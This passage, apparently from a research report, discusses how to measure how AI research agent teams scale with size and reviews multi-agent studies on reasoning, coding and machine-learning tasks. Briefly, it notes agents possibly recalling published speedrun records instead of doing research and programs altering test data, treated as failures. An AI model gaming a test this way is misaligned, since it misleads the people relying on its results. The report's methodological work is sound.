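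If an experimenter gave each agent its own GPU and measured a slope of 0.6, using that slope as p in a forecast with fixed compute would overstate the benefit of extra copies twofold.

Running the experiment both ways gives two slopes, but these don't show which inputs the penalty applies to. Slopes of 0.3 and 0.6 fit λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 if the penalty applies to all inputs, but they fit λ = 0.43 and α = 0.7 equally well if it applies only to the number of researchers. Changing the agents' speed would distinguish the two cases. With team size and compute fixed, agents that think twice as fast should cut the time to target by 19 per cent in the first case and 38 per cent in the second.

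That test needs a problem on which agents spend much of their time reasoning. In a 104-hour campaign by *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on improving models after their main training run, agents spent 3.6 per cent of their session time reasoning and 87 per cent waiting for jobs to finish. Reasoning instantly would have saved them little time.

The slopes above also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. An experimenter could check this by running every team size at several levels of compute. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the agents cuts the time by the same percentage at every level. If labour and compute are complements, doubling the agents cuts the time by a larger percentage when compute is plentiful.

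*AutoScientists* (2026) has already made part of this comparison. It kept the team of agents the same and varied only the number of GPUs. With four GPUs, the team completed experiments 2.18 times as fast as with one, but research progress does not necessarily speed up by the same factor.

Holding compute fixed also takes more than keeping the number of GPUs constant. In an early stage, *CompoundingKernel* (2026) ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. Agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each, but the GPUs were busy only about 13 per cent of the time. Each reservation also covered preparatory work that didn't need the GPU. After a restart that moved some of this work elsewhere and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs. If an experiment had varied the number of agents before the restart,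 delays from the queue would have looked like a severe parallelism penalty.

### Team sizes and repeated runs

A full experiment could run teams of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents ten times each with fixed compute, and ten times each with compute that grows with the team. The wide range of team sizes matters at least as much as the number of runs. The table gives the approximate 95 per cent margin of error on the exponent, assuming that times to target typically vary between runs by a factor of 1.65.

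| Team sizes | Runs at each size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3 | ±0.37 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10 | ±0.20 |
| 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 3 | ±0.13 |
| 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 10 | ±0.07 |

Three runs with up to eight agents are too few to distinguish an exponent of 0.3 from one of 0.6. Matching the precision of the last row with these small teams would take about 80 runs at each size.

Large teams are expensive, and existing experiments include few of them. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 single agents and ten teams of ten on each of 12 tasks. It tested larger teams, of up to 100 agents, on only four tasks, with one to five runs at each size.

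Athanor's campaign cost about $11,800, or roughly $28 for each hour of an agent's session, and GPUs accounted for 91 per cent of that. At the same rate, one run at each of the five team sizes would cost about $46,000 from an 80-hour baseline, if compute grows with the team and λ is 0.6. Ten runs at each size would cost about $460,000. Athanor used about seven GPUs per agent, so the ten runs would cost around $100,000 on a problem that needs only one GPU per agent.

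### The problem and its targets

The problem should have room for improvement well beyond the highest target. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, ten teams of ten and two teams of 50 reached or nearly reached the maximum score, which leaves little to compare. The experiments that agents run also have to be short. A 256-agent team that needs 2.9 hours has time for only seven 25-minute training runs in succession, so results at that size would mostly reflect the limit set by sequential steps.

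Setup time has a similar effect. If every team needs an extra hour to set up before it can make progress, the exponent estimated from 1 and 256 agents falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The experimenter should therefore start timing when all agents have a working copy of the code.

The speedrun's records are public, so agents that start from an old record may remember or look up the later improvements and finish quickly without doing any research. Agents that start from the latest record can't do this, but nobody knows which targets are achievable from there. Changing the model or the training data would make remembered solutions less useful, and there would still be good reason to think that large improvements exist.

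Using several targets protects against choosing a bad one. A team may reach an easy target by luck with its first experiment, and single agents may never reach a hard one. Leaving out those failed runs would make single agents look faster than they are and make the estimated exponent too low. The analysis should count a run that hasn't reached the target after 200 hours as taking more than 200 hours. Medical researchers treat survival times the same way when patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

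### Lucky scores

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a team can appear to have improved a model when it hasn't. Large teams have more chances to get lucky because they run more experiments. If random variation has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will look like an improvement of about 2.5 per cent, and the best of 10,000 like 3.9 per cent. A large team would then pass its targets too early, which makes the exponent look too high.

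The remedy is to rerun each apparent success several times and count only those that hold up. To make speedrun results comparable, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reran past records on its own GPUs, so that old and new entries were timed the same way, and counted any program that altered the test data as a failure.

Agents also need scores they can't influence. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested teams of up to eight agents, each with its own GPU, on machine learning competitions. When agents measured their own results, the team's average percentile rank was 57 after 24 hours and 56 after 72 hours. When the system scored results on fixed data that the agents couldn't see, the rank rose from 72 to 76 over the same period. An experimenter using the agents' own scores could have mistaken measurement noise for ideas getting harder to find.

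### One agent with more time

A single agent should also work n times as long as a team of n. If each agent has its own GPU, both then use the same total labour and compute, but only the team works in parallel. Under the law of motion, the single agent should get at least as far as the team, and its lead shows how much progress the team loses to the parallelism penalty.

In practice, the single agent can fall behind for other reasons. On one task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas two agents working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one. A parallelism penalty can't produce that result. More likely, a single agent gets stuck on one approach during a long session, while two agents can try two. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that agents slow down as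 their sessions grow, and its method has them periodically discard what has built up.

Teams would look better than they are if the single agent they are compared with stalled. If one agent takes 120 hours instead of 80 because its session has grown too long, and 16 agents still take 15 hours, the estimated exponent rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The single agent should therefore start fresh sessions at regular intervals and carry its code and notes forward, and agents in teams should do the same.

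Repeated single-agent runs also show how fast a team would be if its members never communicated. The shortest time in each random group of runs serves as the time for one such team. Wang and colleagues use a similar method for scores, averaging the best score over every possible group of a given size.

### Scaffolds and logs

The scaffold, the software that divides the agents' work and passes messages between them, can affect the result as much as the number of agents does. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, some teams shared a forum, while others had a manager, one agent that assigned all the work. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. All these teams had ten agents, so the comparison can't show whether a manager reduces progress by the same share at every team size or by a growing share. Repeating every team size with at least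 two scaffolds would show whether the better scaffold shifts the line or changes its slope.

A scaffold can also change with team size by accident. In the teams of 64 and 100 agents, the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest ones, so it showed those agents less of the earlier work. This could cause part of any fall in performance at those sizes.

Using the same scaffold for every team size measures how well that scaffold works as the team grows. Choosing the best scaffold for each size comes closer to what a company would do. With 100 agents, for example, the company could run ten separate teams of ten and keep the best result. This arrangement beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both, so an experiment that allowed only single teams would overstate the penalty.

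The logs should record how often agents repeat an experiment, how long they wait for GPUs or for each other, how busy the GPUs are and how much the agents read and write. In *ENPIRE*, robots were in use for a smaller share of the time as the team grew, because agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work. This points to communication as a source of overhead, which the time to target alone would not show.

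### What would refute a constant exponent

The law of motion predicts more than a straight line. If its exponent is constant, all teams should follow the same path of progress at different speeds, so stretching each team's time axis by the right factor should make the curves coincide. This test needs no estimate of β. Three results would count against a constant exponent:

- **The slope changes with team size.** If 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence, the exponent is 0.80 between 1 and 16 agents but only 0.26 between 16 and 256. Ten runs at each size would usually detect a fall that large, but not a fall from 0.65 to 0.55.
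- **The slope changes with the target.** The penalty would then depend on how far the research has come, for instance because fewer directions remain open for agents to divide between them.
- **Larger teams take longer.** No positive exponent allows this.

AIRA_2's results suggest that the exponent can depend on the target. The curve fitted to its teams' results implies an exponent of about 0.9 between one and eight agents for reaching the 50th percentile, and about 1.2 for the 60th. An exponent above 1 means that eight agents were more than eight times as fast as one, so the single agent may have stalled in the way described above. Repeating the test with fresh sessions would show whether the difference remains.

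A straight line up to 256 agents would rule out models in which gains run out within that range, and any limit on usable agents for that problem and scaffold would have to be above 256.

### Other experiments on the same models

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment with random amounts of labour and compute, and suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. This design is close to running every team size at several levels of compute, so one set of runs could estimate both the elasticity and the parallelism penalty. AI agents may replace experiments with thinking more or less easily than people do, so their elasticity may differ from people's. However, the agents' elasticity is the relevant one for forecasts of fully automated research.

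Randomly assigned budgets could also address the disagreement between the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which depends on whether experiments have to run at close to the size of the largest models. An experimenter could limit some teams to small models and allow others larger ones, then test every team's improvements on a much larger model. If the improvements found on small models work just as well on the much larger one, scarce compute is less of an obstacle. This test would cost far more than a speedrun, and only a few companies could run it at the size of the leading models.

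AI companies could contribute without running experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power, both relatively easy to record. It also proposes randomised trials comparing people with AI systems on research tasks, which would take much more effort. Records of staff and compute alone would not identify λ, because companies change both in response to how research is going. But the records would show how much compute each AI researcher has in practice, and so whether a forecast should use the exponent for fixed compute, the one for growing compute or something in between.

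## Experiments that vary team size on reasoning and coding tasks

Most experiments with teams of AI agents use exam questions, office tasks and small programming jobs. Researchers usually record how often a team succeeds or how much text it processes, but rarely how long it takes to reach a fixed score, so the results don't give a value for λ. They do show how often agents repeat each other and how much effort they put into communicating, two possible causes of a parallelism penalty.

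### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four team structures on six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. Most teams had three agents, so the results are better evidence about the effects of structure than of size.

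In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without choosing between them. Decentralised teams debated for three rounds. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an extra agent that divided the task and checked the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three of the five arrangements.

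| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on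 office tasks and web research but fell far behind them in Minecraft, scoring 33 per cent.

Part of the gain in financial analysis may come from teams doing more work. Kim and colleagues meant to give teams and single agents equal budgets, but their listed limits allow a single agent 10 steps and a debating team 27. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and debating teams took 26.1.

They conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases in software repair and command-line work, although each case rested on only 20 tasks. Their regression gives weaker support, because the term that would show extra agents helping less on easier tasks has a p-value of 0.105 once they allow for the results coming from just six benchmarks. Only one term remains significant after both of their statistical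 corrections, and it shows the less surprising result that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on.

### Performance as teams grow

In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little from growing beyond five.

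Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that performance tends to rise and then fall as teams grow. They tested every team size from one to eight with two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The agents in each team were copies of one model with different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and then the first agent gave the team's answer.

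With the small models (7 and 8 billion parameters), accuracy only declined as the team grew. The larger models (70 and 72 billion) were sometimes more accurate with a few more agents. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61 per cent of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. For that test, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that teams of every size had equally long conversations to read. Accuracy still rose and then fell, so they attribute the fall to poor coordination rather than to longer conversations.

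The samples are too small to establish the shape of the curve. Each subject had 17 questions, which every team answered three times, so in algebra four agents got 37 of 51 answers right and eight agents got 33. Several curves also have a different shape. On logical reasoning, Llama 3.1-70B was 27 percentage points less accurate with eight agents than with one. Its accuracy in philosophy fell and then partly recovered. When the researchers repeated the experiment with AutoGen, an established framework for agent discussions, algebra scores dropped from 75 per cent with five agents to 50 per cent with six. Such an abrupt fall looks more like chance or a technical fault than the effect of coordination gradually becoming harder.

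There is still fairly good evidence that adding agents can reduce accuracy, because the effect appears in both studies and with several models. But a company could avoid the loss by splitting a large team into smaller ones or leaving some agents idle.

### How many agents contribute independent evidence

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure repetition directly. Their law starts from a formula that statisticians use for surveys in which people from the same area give similar answers. Suppose each of n agents answers a question correctly with probability p. If the answers are independent, the share of correct answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n agents then supply only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones:

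n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, for example, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with team size, as ρ = c · n^(−γ), which gives

n_eff = n / (1 + c(n − 1) · n^(−γ))

They write β for the exponent, but this report uses γ because β also denotes idea difficulty. If γ is 0, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, the effective team size keeps growing, roughly in proportion to n^γ. If γ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the actual team size.

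This law was fitted to teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Every agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before revising, it read the other agents' answers in the debate condition and only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition. The main estimate of n_eff comes from the variety of final answers, so it is 1 when all agents agree and n when they all differ. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent, with the team's answer decided by vote.

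| Task and condition | c | γ | n_eff with 30 agents | One agent, first answer | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions, debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| The same, self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Graduate-level science, debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| The same, self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems, debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 26.4 |
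| The same, self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 28.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the agents nearly always agreed before they communicated, so there was little variety for debate to remove. On the word problems, debate cut the effective team size from 6.1 to 1.8. Reading colleagues' answers to unrelated questions had no such effect, which suggests that agents converged because they saw their colleagues' answers to the same question, not because they had more text to read.

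Debating teams were still about as accurate as the others, because most of the extra variety without debate was in the wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how strongly agents tended to be right or wrong together, 30 self-correcting agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones on the word problems, and 30 debating agents to about 1.1. The large improvement over a single first answer came from revising and had little to do with team size, since the average agent's accuracy hardly changed between teams of 2 and teams of 30.

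In programming too, the measured amount of repetition depends heavily on what counts as repetition. In a pilot with 30 short programming problems, ten self-correcting agents wrote the equivalent of 3.7 different programs per problem, and ten debating agents wrote 1.9. When programs were compared by which tests they passed, the figures fell to 1.2 and 1.1. Both teams solved 23 of the problems, one more than a single agent.

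Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted power laws to their data and to older studies of human groups, including the rope-pulling measurements that Maximilien Ringelmann published in 1913. In Ringelmann's data, total force grew with the number of people to the power of 0.55, which happens to be close to forecasters' values of λ. The effective size of debating AI teams grew with exponents of 0.01 to 0.13. These AI exponents describe the variety of a team's answers, which is not a measure of output as force is. Thirty people who all gave the right answer would have an effective team size of 1. The AI exponents therefore don't show that a thousand copies would be scarcely more useful than one, as they would if they were values of λ.

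### How team structure changes repetition

Bertalanič and Fortuna show why letting each agent read fewer colleagues' answers may only delay agreement rather than preserve variety. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority keeps its answer with probability q each time it reads a majority member's view. After reading k such colleagues in each of t rounds, it still disagrees with probability q^(kt). Reading two colleagues for six rounds therefore has the same effect as reading four for three rounds. In teams of ten working on word problems, both arrangements produced nearly the same agreement, between 0.66 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The match was looser after a single round and on questions where the agents disagreed widely at the start.

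Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models lowered c on all three tasks, for example from 0.85 to 0.54 on the multiple-choice questions. Under the fitted law, that drop would raise the maximum effective team size from 1.2 to 1.9, but mixed teams of 30 achieved only 1.3. When the researchers fitted the law to small teams and used it to predict larger ones, the average error was 5.5 per cent for teams of Qwen2.5-7B and 27 per cent for mixed teams. Small pilots may therefore be a poor guide to how larger mixed teams perform, and mixed teams are the arrangement a company would most want to test.

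An orchestrator can reduce repetition by giving agents different work. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.41 for centralised teams and 0.50 for debating teams. They describe redundancy both as the similarity of the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, so the figures show only that centralised teams were less redundant, not by how much.

### What communication costs

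In the discussions that Li and colleagues ran, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) grew with the square of the team size. Two agents speaking for three rounds produce six messages, and because each speaker reads every earlier message, they read 15 in total, counting repeats. A team of eight, four times as large, produces 24 messages and reads 276, which is about 18 times as much reading.

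Debate uses many tokens for the same reason. On the multiple-choice questions, a 30-agent debate used about 91,000 input tokens per effective agent, compared with 7,500 for self-correction.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the total number of turns grows with team size to the power of 1.7, but their estimate mixes the effect of team size with that of team structure. Teams of three averaged 11 to 26 turns, depending on how they communicated, and the 44 turns of the hybrid teams pull the curve upwards. The researchers' prediction of 157 turns for a team of ten is therefore weak evidence of how many turns a team with any particular structure would take.

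*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) covers the widest range of team sizes. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. All agents ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Turbo. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose again, and Wu and colleagues interpret this low point as the most efficient team size.

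That interpretation is doubtful, because the total number of tokens rose throughout. A simple formula for token use gives the same pattern. Suppose a project needs 64 units of text for planning, 10 for each agent's own work and n² for communication among n agents. The amount per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 26 units, because they share the planning. But the total rises from 75 units with one agent to 208 with eight and 1,408 with 32. A company paying for a finished application would find one agent cheapest, and would add more only if they finished sooner or built something better. The experiment with different team sizes did not measure completion time or the quality of the application.

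Wu and colleagues then designed a more structured team, based on Brooks's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team. A coordinator assigns specialist roles and passes on most of the information, so specialists rarely need to contact each other. This team produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as teams built with existing frameworks. However, it took longer, so a coordinator can slow a team down even while limiting communication.

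### Do stronger models behave differently?

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research benchmark with three later models.

| Model | One agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 50 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 | 41% |

The two Gemini models gained much more from teams than the original nine models, whose average rose from 32 to 35 per cent with the best team structure. Even the independent teams beat single agents with both Gemini models, though not with GPT-5.2. Hybrid teams did not do best with any of the three newer models, although the regression predicted that they would with all of them. Rules about team structure can evidently go out of date within one generation of models.

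In the tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of stronger models repeated each other more. On the word problems, a debating team of 30 agents had an effective size of 1.8 independent agents with Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.2 with the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, got 87 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right on its own. Five debating copies of it had an effective size of 1.02.

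Much of this increase in agreement comes from stronger models being right more often. When a question has only one correct answer, agents that all find it must agree, and the team loses nothing. The trend therefore doesn't show that copies of stronger models would repeat each other more on open research problems, where many ideas could be useful. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the strongest model in their study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only as a single agent. It answered 97 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which leaves a team almost no room to improve.

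### Why the scores do not convert into λ

An apparent exponent is easy to calculate from these results. In financial analysis, centralised teams of three raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, a factor of 1.8. If success grew as a power of the number of agents, the exponent would be 0.54, or 0.43 if the orchestrator counts as a fourth agent. The same calculation for Minecraft, without counting the orchestrator, gives −0.64.

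These numbers are not estimates of λ. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if one agent already succeeded 80 per cent of the time, a perfect team of three would have an apparent exponent of only 0.20. Doubling the success rate also does not mean working twice as fast, since the remaining tasks may be much harder.

Many of the teams also worked on one question together instead of dividing up a larger job. Ten agents that would write nearly identical code if given the same task can still write ten different functions in parallel if each is assigned its own. A team can therefore have an effective size close to 1 and still face almost no parallelism penalty on work that someone can divide in advance. Effective team size matters more when several agents choose the next experiment or judge whether a result is real, because the team then benefits from independent opinions.

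These experiments also leave out time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents spoke one after another, so a larger team could only take longer. When a team and a single agent have equal budgets, comparing their scores can miss a gain in speed. If three agents each do a third of the work at the same time and match the score of one agent, they could finish in a third of the time. That would mean no parallelism penalty, but the scores would show no benefit from the team.

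Researchers could instead rerun these benchmarks and measure how long teams of each size take to reach a set target. Reasoning and short programming problems need very little experiment compute, so the slope would mostly reflect how well agents work in parallel on such problems. It would not reflect how well they do so on research that depends on long experiments.

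## Experiments that vary team size on machine learning research

Some experiments give AI agents problems that resemble machine learning research, such as speeding up a program or training a small language model. The agents have to try changes, measure the results and build on them, so these experiments come closer to measuring λ than experiments with exam questions do. The few that record how long teams of different sizes take mostly imply exponents between about 0.4 and 0.7. Others give a single agent and a team the same total budget. The teams usually do better, more likely because the single agents got stuck than because the exponent is above 1.

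If one agent takes time T₁ to reach a result and n agents take Tₙ, the exponent is ln(T₁/Tₙ) / ln n, which is the slope of the log-log graph described earlier.

### One to fifteen workers

*Stateless Language Agents* reports running times for teams of up to 15 workers. In its system, an adviser agent assigns experiments to the workers, which start every attempt in a fresh session. All the agents ran GPT-5.5. The researchers stopped each team after it had used one billion tokens on a task from Anthropic, or 700 million on each of four programming tasks. Anthropic's task is to speed up a kernel for a simulated chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles the kernel takes, so lower is better. One of the programming tasks is to rewrite the version-control system Git in another programming language.

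| Workers | Kernel task, hours | Final cycles | Local exponent | Programming tasks, mean hours | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 | – | 62.1 | – |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 | 0.84 | 22.6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 | 0.89 | 14.4 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 0.69 |

Over the whole range of team sizes, the exponent is ln(98.1/14.8) / ln 15 = 1.89/2.71 = 0.70 for the kernel task and ln(62.1/8.5) / ln 15 = 0.73 for the programming tasks. On the kernel task, the exponent drops sharply after seven workers, as it would if the team were approaching a limit. The drop may be chance, because the programming tasks show no such drop and most of the figures come from single runs.

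These are times to use up a budget, which can differ from times to reach a target. The difference may be large on the kernel task, even though all four teams finished within six cycles of each other, because a team may have reached its final score long before its tokens ran out. Scores from a quarter of the way through the budget allow a rough check. By then, the single worker had reached 1,151 cycles in 27.5 hours, while the 15 workers had reached only 1,325 in 4.3 hours. The exponent for reaching 1,151 cycles is therefore below ln(27.5/4.3) / ln 15, or 0.69. It would be only 0.23 if the single worker needed all 27.5 hours and the 15 workers needed the full 14.8 hours of their run.

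The kernel results also suggest why the exponent is below 1. Over the full budget, 15 workers got the same score from the same number of tokens as one worker, so they wasted little work on duplication. However, they used the tokens only 6.6 times as fast. The adviser hands out work in rounds, so fast workers may have had to wait for slow ones. Parallel work was also less productive early in the run. After a quarter of the tokens, the team of seven was 337 cycles behind the single worker. Three workers using Claude Opus 4.8 got down to 1,039 cycles, so the other teams still had some room for improvement, which makes it less likely that they ended level only because they had all come close to the best possible score.

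On the programming tasks, the final scores varied too much for running time to indicate the pace of progress. When translating software from Dart into Haskell, teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers scored 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. When writing a Lua compiler, the single worker scored 93.4 with a quarter of its tokens, while the team of 15 scored 89.6 with all of its own. The figure of 0.73 therefore describes how quickly larger teams used tokens on these tasks, and is weak evidence of how quickly they improved the software.

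None of these tasks needs a GPU, so a shortage of compute for experiments should have had little effect. In the law of motion, this means the labour share α is close to 1, and the measured exponent is closer to λ than to Forethought's p of 0.3.

### Robots with an agent each

In *ENPIRE*, one agent took about five hours on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, and eight agents took about two hours, which gives ln(5/2) / ln 8 = 0.44. A second task required a robot to insert pins into 4-millimetre-wide holes and succeed 50 times in a row. One agent took more than an hour and a half, and eight agents took about 40 minutes, which gives ln(90/40) / ln 8 = 0.39.

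The times are approximate, and small errors matter over such a narrow range of team sizes. If one agent really took 4.5 hours on the first task and eight took 2.25, the exponent would be 0.33. With 5.5 and 1.75 hours, it would be 0.55.

Luck may also have had a large effect. Each agent worked on its own copy of the training code and adopted successful changes from the others. In one run on the pin task, a single idea raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later improvements added about one point each. If other runs were similar, a team's time would depend heavily on when one of its agents found the most important idea.

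Each agent had its own GPU as well as its own robot, so the exponents correspond to λ rather than p. Both are below Forethought's value of 0.6. They are also hard to reconcile with a penalty that applies only to the number of researchers, because with α = 0.5 that version of the law gives a slope of at least 0.5 for any positive λ.

The larger teams also needed many more tokens. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents, but much faster at eight. A company with a fixed budget for running AI models would therefore gain less from larger teams than these times suggest.

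### Several short searches or one long one

*From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared one long search with five short ones on 50 financial research problems. Agents had to turn an idea from an analyst's report into a "factor", a formula for ranking Chinese shares, and improve it by testing it on past prices. Either one agent worked for ten rounds, or five agents worked separately for two rounds each. With five agents, the best result on the development data went on to the final test on later prices.

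Under the law of motion, the single agent working for ten rounds should score higher than five agents working for two rounds if λ is below 1. At λ = 0.6, the five agents do as much effective work as one agent does in 5^0.6 × 2 = 5.3 rounds, and at λ = 1 they match its ten rounds. But the parallel searches scored higher with all three models in the comparison.

| Model | One search, ten rounds | Five searches, two rounds each | Implied exponent |
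|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 89.8 | 1.14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 68.0 | 73.0 | 1.14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 1.12 |

The last column assumes that the single agent would have kept improving as fast as it did between rounds six and ten. With DeepSeek's model, the single agent gained about 2.5 points a round, so it would have needed 12.6 rounds to reach 89.8. Five agents needed two rounds, so they were 6.3 times as fast, and ln 6.3 / ln 5 = 1.14.

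The agents can't have made each other more productive, because they never communicated. The long search probably suffered from a poor choice of direction at the start, whereas five searches had five chances to start well. In another test, Deng and colleagues switched models after three of the ten rounds. Starting with the stronger GLM-5.3 and finishing with Qwen3.7-Plus scored 76.4. The opposite order scored 72.3, even though it used the stronger model for seven rounds.

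One agent could get the same benefit by running five short searches in succession and keeping the best. It would take ten rounds to do what five agents do in two, which gives an exponent of exactly 1. The same argument applies to any agents that work independently, so an exponent above 1 suggests that the single agent could have used its time better. The exponent would fall below 1 once the team was large enough to run all the searches needed to reach a target at the same time, because extra agents could not reduce the two rounds that each search takes.

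### When every search gets stuck

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also compared one agent with several on the same total budget. Its four tasks included Anthropic's kernel and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. In autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, tests each version with a five-minute training run and keeps the changes that reduce the error. Each run of the experiment had a budget of $20 or $40, and all the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows averages over three runs.

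| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four agents that share results and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Kernel, cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Autoresearch, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The four separate agents split the budget, so each could do about a quarter as much work as the single agent. At λ = 0.6, they would supply 57 per cent as much effective work in total. They still beat the single agent on three tasks and matched it on autoresearch. If each spent money at the same rate as the single agent, they also finished in a quarter of the time, but the published results don't include elapsed times.

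The four separate agents improved their contest score by only 1.2 per cent and their kernel by only 2.4 per cent in the second half of the budget. On the kernel task, single agents spent two thirds of their money on turns that produced no new version, usually because they had decided that no further improvement was possible. One gave up at 1,710 cycles, although teams later got below 1,100. The tie on autoresearch is therefore weak evidence for an exponent of 1, because searches that stall at the same score may have reached it at very different speeds.

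Communication alone didn't prevent this. After a team that shared its results stalled on the contest task, another 30 attempts per agent improved its score by only 1.4 per cent. In the third arrangement, all four agents periodically discarded their notes and earlier versions and restarted from the team's best solution.

A further test gave the single agent a fresh start too, with all three groups clearing their history and making 30 more attempts per agent on the contest task. The single agent improved its score by 4.5 per cent, the four separate agents by 7.0 per cent and the communicating team by 9.2 per cent. If these gains measured the pace of progress, the exponents would be ln(7.0/4.5) / ln 4 = 0.32 for separate agents and ln(9.2/4.5) / ln 4 = 0.52 for the team. Both are far below 1, as expected if giving every group a fresh start corrects the comparison. But the groups started from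 different scores, and the gains varied so much over three runs that even the ranking of the groups could be due to chance.

### Sixteen GPUs and one agent

The developers of SkyPilot, a tool for running computing jobs, tried autoresearch with 16 GPUs. The error fell from 1.003 to 0.974 over about eight hours. They estimated that one GPU would have taken 72 hours to reach the same result. This ninefold speed-up gives an exponent of ln 9 / ln 16 = 0.79, which looks like a fairly small parallelism penalty.

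However, a single copy of Claude Code ran all the experiments, so the figure measures the benefit of running more experiments at once with the number of researchers held constant. In the law of motion, that benefit depends on the weight of compute, 1 − α, as well as on λ. The 0.79 therefore does not measure the gain from copying AI researchers.

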